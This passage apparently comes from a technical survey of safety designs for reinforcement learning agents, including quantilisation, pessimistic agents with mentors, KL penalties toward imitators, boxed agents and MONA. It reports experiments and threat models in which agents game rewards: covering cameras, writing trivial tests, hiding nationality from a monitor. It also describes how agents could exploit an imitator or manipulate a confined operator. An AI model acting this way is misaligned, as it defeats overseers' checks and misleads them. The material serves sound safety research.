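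Bayes-optimal agents may still explore too little in this class, so the main result uses Thompson sampling. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for it for a while, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, about one in a hundred of its initial draws would come from the ordinary mixture, and the agent would probably then leave the circle and discover that there is no hell. Wyeth and colleagues show that in any computable game, even one whose rules the agents do not know, the probability that each agent's policy is within any chosen margin of the best reply tends to 1. They find it hard to justify the assumption that all agents share an oracle. The assumption is more plausible for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its world.

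Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts what it will do after each available action and picks the action with the highest predicted value, instead of planning. Catt and colleagues suggested that it converges to AIXI, but Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in the argument. Catt and colleagues had assumed that the agent's policy was in its class of policies without constructing such a class. Reflective oracles now provide one. The argument also needed a technical condition on the agent's behaviour in situations it does not reach, and nobody had shown that this condition held for any choice of classes.

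Kim and Lee removed that condition by making the agent take a random action with a small probability. Given a grain of truth, the agent's value eventually comes within a fixed margin of the optimum, and the margin shrinks with the exploration rate. The random actions can be very rare. In the corresponding theorem for their own model-free agent, a margin of 0.1 with $\gamma = 0.99$ allows at most one random action per 10,000 steps on average. However, the guarantee compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation, so it still holds for an agent whose random action has landed it in a trap.

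*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that, like joint AIXI, predict their own actions and percepts together. But it uses reflective oracles to ensure that the class of possible universes includes the ones these agents inhabit, so it doesn't have to treat the actions as adversarial. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions and therefore higher prior probability, which makes an agent's own choice evidence about what others will do. If two identical copies play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, each copy can expect the other to make the same choice and may therefore cooperate. The paper proves that the agents approach a state in which each agent's policy is nearly the best according to that agent's own beliefs. The policy may not be nearly the best in fact, because those beliefs may still be wrong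 about actions the agent never takes.

### Hypotheses that cover only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, accepts that no hypothesis will describe the whole world. A household robot might know exactly how a cup falls but have little idea what the people in the house will do. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis $M$ therefore gives each action $a$ a set of probability distributions, $M(a)$. It is true if the actual distribution always lies in this set, even if it changes from step to step in response to what the agent has done. The agent values an action by the worst distribution in the set:

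$$f^M(a) = \min_{p\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_p(r).$$

In the dispenser example, the hypothesis that one dispenser "dispenses a reward with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, in any pattern" is true. Its worst case is 0.4, so an agent that has settled on this hypothesis takes the certain 0.6 from the other dispenser. The agent avoids the Bayesian agent's mistake without learning the exact rate.

Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the highest worst-case reward available under a true hypothesis $M$. Over $T$ rounds, regret is $T\max_a f^M(a)$ minus the agent's expected total reward in the least favourable world that $M$ allows, where $f^M(a)$ is the worst-case expected reward of action $a$ under $M$. For learning problems with a finite number of states and episodes of fixed length, they prove that this regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per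 episode shrinks to zero. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Regret against the best policy in hindsight is a stricter measure, but in some of these problems it must grow exponentially with episode length.

A vague hypothesis gives a weak guarantee. For example, "anything can happen" is always true, but it guarantees nothing. The guarantee also allows an agent to waste reward when the environment turns out better than the worst case. Suppose the best true hypothesis guarantees a reward of 0.4 per step, but through good luck the agent could get 0.7. An agent that loses 0.3 per step to pointless actions still has no regret by this measure.

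*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent of this kind, built for simple problems without states. The agent stores a finite list of weighted distributions, each with a number added to its expected reward. When an observation rules out some possible futures, ordinary conditioning discards them, but this agent adds their value to the stored number, so the plan that was best before the observation remains the best afterwards. With only one distribution per hypothesis, the method reduces to Bayes' rule. In an environment whose probabilities were partly unknown, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. It also chose the better option in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave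 a visible thousand dollars behind.

Worst-case planning does not protect an agent against corrupted observations. Appel and Kosoy's agent calculates its reward from its action and its observation, so a cleaning robot of this type could still increase its reward by covering its camera. Planning for the worst case might even strengthen this incentive. In the worst case, people drop more crumbs and cleaning gains the robot nothing, but a covered camera shows no dirt however much they drop.

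## Agents that optimise less

A cleaning robot covers its camera when that plan earns more reward than any other. If it only needed a good score, it might clean the floor instead. Some designs therefore leave the reward channel unchanged and make the agent pursue reward less strongly. The agent may choose at random among good options, be cautious about unfamiliar plans, stay close to human behaviour or plan only a short way ahead.

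### Choosing at random among good states

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, in which an agent chooses at random among good options instead of searching for the best one. Everitt and colleagues apply it to worlds where some states give false rewards. Their agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes there and stays.

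In the earlier example with six states, an agent that maximised observed reward settled in state 6, which appeared to be worth 1 but might be worth only 1/6. With $\delta = 0.5$, a quantilising agent would choose among states 3, 4, 5 and 6. Its average true reward would be 0.75 if all the observed rewards were true and 0.54 if states 1 and 6 were corrupt. Compared with the maximising agent, it would get 0.25 less in the first case and 0.375 more in the second.

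The general guarantee needs the same easy world as before, with $N$ states, none of them known to be safe, and at most $q$ corrupt. Because at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$, at least $(1-\delta)N$ should qualify for the random choice. In the worst case, $q$ of them are corrupt and worth nothing, while the rest are worth at least $\delta$. The average true reward is therefore at least

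$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

This argument skips a step. The assumption concerns true rewards, but the agent selects states by their observed rewards, so it may miss a good state whose observed reward is corrupt. Counting those cases separately gives a slightly higher minimum, so the formula holds.

A higher $\delta$ makes each honest state worth more but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. With $x = 1-\delta$, the formula becomes $1 + q/N - x - q/(Nx)$, which is largest when $x = \sqrt{q/N}$. The best threshold is therefore $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/N}$, which gives a guarantee of $(1-\sqrt{q/N})^2$. With 100 states and one corrupt state, $\delta$ is 0.9. The guarantee is calculated for ten qualifying states, one of them corrupt, so the agent averages at least $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. With two corrupt states it averages at least 0.74, whereas both Bayesian agents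 that Everitt and colleagues studied could lose 0.99 per step.

The guarantee falls quickly as corruption spreads, to 0.47 if a tenth of the states are corrupt and 0.25 if a quarter are. An agent that ignored its rewards and picked states at random would average at least 0.5, because good states are assumed to be plentiful. The quantilising agent's guarantee exceeds 0.5 only if fewer than about 8.6% of states are corrupt. Its actual performance may be higher, since the formula counts every honest state as worth only $\delta$.

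Randomness helps only because inflated rewards attract the agent. If faults were spread randomly across states, choosing at random would not help. The kind of randomness also matters. Suppose 99 doors lead to a shower with a false reward of 1 and one door leads to a kitchen with a true reward of 0.9. An agent that usually takes the best-looking door and sometimes a random one will spend nearly all its time in the shower. A quantilising agent chooses randomly between the two rooms, so it has an even chance of choosing the kitchen.

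In most tasks, an agent cannot earn reward by standing still. For these tasks, Everitt and colleagues define an agent that chooses among policies. It looks for policies that earn their reward in separate sets of states, and favours those that earn it in many states. Drawing at random from all the high-scoring policies would not work, because many of them might be different routes to the same corrupt state. The guarantee is often weak, since an agent that spends much of its time travelling earns little in any one state. The agent must also estimate the value of every fixed policy, which is impractical.

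How well this would work depends on how rare the bad policies are. In CoastRunners, going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning the race, so an agent that accepted a 20% lower score could choose from many winning policies. Wireheading might raise observed reward by much more, but Everitt and colleagues suggest that it may require an unusual sequence of actions, which an agent choosing at random would seldom select.

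"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" tested the simple version of the quantilising agent on a five-by-five grid. One tile showed an observed reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Depending on the test, the grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. The softmax agent picks actions at random but favours those it values more.

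| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

An even choice between the corrupt tile and the goal tiles would earn 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 on average with one, two and four goals. The quantilising agents came close to this with two or four goals. With one goal and $\delta = 0.8$, the threshold that the formula recommends for one corrupt state in 25, the agent nearly always ended up on the corrupt tile. The formula's guarantee of 0.64 did not apply, because most tiles were worth only 0.1. The result also suggests that the program, unlike the idealised agent, did not choose evenly between the two tiles. Earnings also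 vary widely around the averages, since an agent that settles on one tile earns either about 0.9 or about nothing.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

A quantilising agent has to visit every state before it chooses, including any that are dangerous. The pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter designed avoids what it has not seen. At each step, it ranks its models of the world by their current weight and takes the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst value among these models is highest:

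$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}).$$

Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.85. The agent considers the first two. A plan worth 0.9 under one of them and 0.2 under the other scores 0.2, so the agent prefers a plan worth 0.5 under both.

A pessimistic agent might never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It asks the mentor when this value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or when its pessimistic value is 0.

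Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Both results assume realisability for the environment and the mentor's policy. The agent can also surpass its mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

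Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the agent typing its own reward. With high probability, the agent will not be the one to cause it for the first time:

$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w_\mu}.$$

Here $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. The proof uses a second model, which copies the true environment until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. $c_E$ is the weight of this model relative to the true one, and it stays constant until $E$ happens because the two make identical predictions until then. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the second model stays among those that the agent considers, and any plan that immediately causes $E$ scores 0. The agent then either finds a better plan or asks its mentor. Leike and Hutter used the same kind of hypothesis to trap AIXI in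 a useless routine, but here it keeps the agent from causing $E$.

The theorem is attractive mainly because the designers do not have to describe $E$ or even think of it. The agent's model class must contain programs that can recognise the event, and the mentor must not cause it. The theorem strengthens the earlier argument that a pessimistic agent would not test the operators' keyboard. A typing error could refute the model in which only the operators' satisfaction determines the reward, but not one in which the keyboard determines the reward and disaster follows if the agent touches it.

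The required pessimism may be extreme. Suppose the mentor has chosen every action for a long period, the true environment now has half the weight, and the model of ruin takes 20 more bits to describe than the true environment. For a 99% guarantee, $\beta$ must then be within about five billionths of 1.

There are also models in which harmless events lead to ruin. "The agent vacuums the attic" is as unprecedented as "the agent types its own reward", and under the theorem the agent tends to avoid both until the mentor has done them. It therefore gives up most of what it could have learned by experiment. Cohen and Hutter still expect it to do modestly better than a human mentor, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. They have not proved this for complex worlds, and they have neither a bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor nor a practical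 algorithm.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models commonly restrain reinforcement learning by penalising an agent for departing from a base policy, usually a model that has learned to predict human text. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice of action it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)},$$

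where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $b$ is the base policy. An agent that is certain to do something to which the base policy gives a probability of 1 in 22,000 has a divergence of about 10 units, or nats. The agent cannot do anything that the base policy rules out completely, since that would make the divergence infinite.

The penalty works as intended if people trust the base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the base policy is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy. Suppose a trusted person would never disable an alarm, but the imitator is uncertain and assigns this a 1% probability. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

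Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this uncertainty. An imitator that considers all computable hypotheses about how people act has, for each hypothesis, another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then switches to near-optimal pursuit of reward. If describing the event, the goal and the switch takes 30 extra bits, the second hypothesis still has at least $2^{-30}$ times the weight of the first when the event happens, because both have predicted the same behaviour until then. An agent can therefore switch to pursuing reward with a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it goes on.

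More training data helps very little. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The same unrefuted hypotheses that make the pessimistic agent cautious therefore allow an agent tied to an imitator to misbehave.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while the model Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, and higher scores gave the agent more reward. The agent's total divergence from the base policy over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed limit.

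When its total divergence from the base policy was limited to 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the program rated as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5 per reply. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once both sides had been silent for a while, the base policy also gave silence a high probability. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained base model's teaching in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85% with the 10-nat agents. In longer conversations with the same total limit, empty turns were at least as frequent, so a low average divergence per token is weak evidence that an agent is behaving as intended.

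The experiment supports the claims that an imitator is slow to rule out simple behaviour and that an agent can exploit this. It does not confirm that reward-seizing plans are simple in the same sense, since silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. The evidence also comes from only six trained agents, after Cohen and colleagues discarded one that had learned too little.

One proposal is to use the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) as the base policy instead. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the person being imitated. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The imitator uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and asks the person for help the remaining 20% of the time. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an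 action a higher probability than the person would. An agent that stays close to the imitator is then guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, and an agent that depends on it must sometimes stop and ask for help.

### A closed room

An agent that maximises only near-term reward has less incentive to seize its reward channel if doing so takes a long time. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a short horizon with physical confinement. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. The agent maximises only the reward of the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and records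 a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and honest work earns 0.6 per step, for a total of 60. If the agent persuades the operator to leave after 40 steps and carry out some plan, it earns 24. A plan that gave the agent control of the world would add nothing to this total, because the episode's rewards would already be final. The agent could still gain by manipulating the operator inside the room.

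The agent learns from a mentor, a second person who takes over for whole episodes. The mentor takes over more often when the agent expects to gain more information from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent's reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of the mentor taking over falls to zero.

The confinement removes the benefit of outside influence, but the agent also has to believe this. It might suspect that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. It could then try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that alters this memory. As with the operators' keyboard, the agent cannot use ordinary evidence to distinguish this model from the correct one.

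Cohen and colleagues address this through the prior. They multiply a model's weight by a factor below 1 for each memory cell it needs while predicting an episode, but they don't penalise memory used between episodes. A model in which rewards depend only on the room can leave the calculation of what happens outside until the door opens. A model with the altered memory has to calculate the operator's later actions before it can predict the reward. If this takes 40 extra cells and the factor is 0.5, the model's weight falls by a factor of about a trillion.

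Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually plan only with models in which outside influence brings no reward. This safety theorem depends on the assumption that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. They argue for this assumption intuitively but do not prove it. As evidence, they report that the better agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This is weak support, because it concerns the memory that trained programs happened to use, not the least memory that any accurate model could use.

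The result also doesn't cover how the agent behaves before it has learned enough. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it could form elaborate plans about the outside world. They admit that it might deceive the operator with a convincing but wrong answer, or threaten harm outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They reply that people could expose bad answers in later episodes, and that the operator could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. The second reply fails if the operator carries out the agent's plan without recognising it. The agent is also as intractable as AIXI.

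### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

A trained agent with a short horizon would be poor at long tasks unless somebody else supplied the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method in which an overseer does this. At each step, the agent maximises only its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which takes long-term consequences into account, as in the experiments on decoupled approval:

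$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\big(r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\big).$$

The overseer must base its approval on its own prediction, not on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show that the agent then has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. So it has no reason to take the first step of a scheme that would benefit it only later, even if the overseer would never detect the scheme. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action.

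Experiments in three settings compared the short-horizon method with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving both the same feedback at each step. In one setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, earning reward when the program passed those tests. The ordinary agent learned to write useless tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The short-horizon agent earned less observed reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

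In another setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an honest agent could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinary agent scored higher by writing more negative summaries for some nationalities, which the monitor did not notice. The short-horizon agent earned about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions.

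The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is closer to the covered camera. An agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for twice the reward. Ordinary agents learned to do this, while short-horizon agents with accurate approval pushed in a single box. The short-horizon method also retrained an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time, which suggests that it changes the agent's incentives and doesn't just keep it from discovering the trick.

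Approval that depends on outcomes brings back the incentive that the short horizon removed. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decisions of a separate, unchanging copy of the model that read the agent's summaries. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, because the hints influenced the copy's decisions.

The method does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. It also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer cannot appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first thought was a blunder. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because people could still mostly detect and correct those systems' tricks. A short horizon also does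 not guarantee safety, since an agent may stumble into the first step of a longer scheme if that step earns immediate reward.

In these experiments, the overseer's approval was often better than a real overseer's would be. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues calculated it from a policy that already performed the task correctly. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this ideal approval with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour.

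| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Short horizon, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Short horizon, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The upper two rows come from data that the original project released, so they are not an independent replication. Heath trained the agent in the last row for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations had a single run. That agent rarely completed the task in any way, so it may have avoided cheating only because it had not yet learned enough to cheat.
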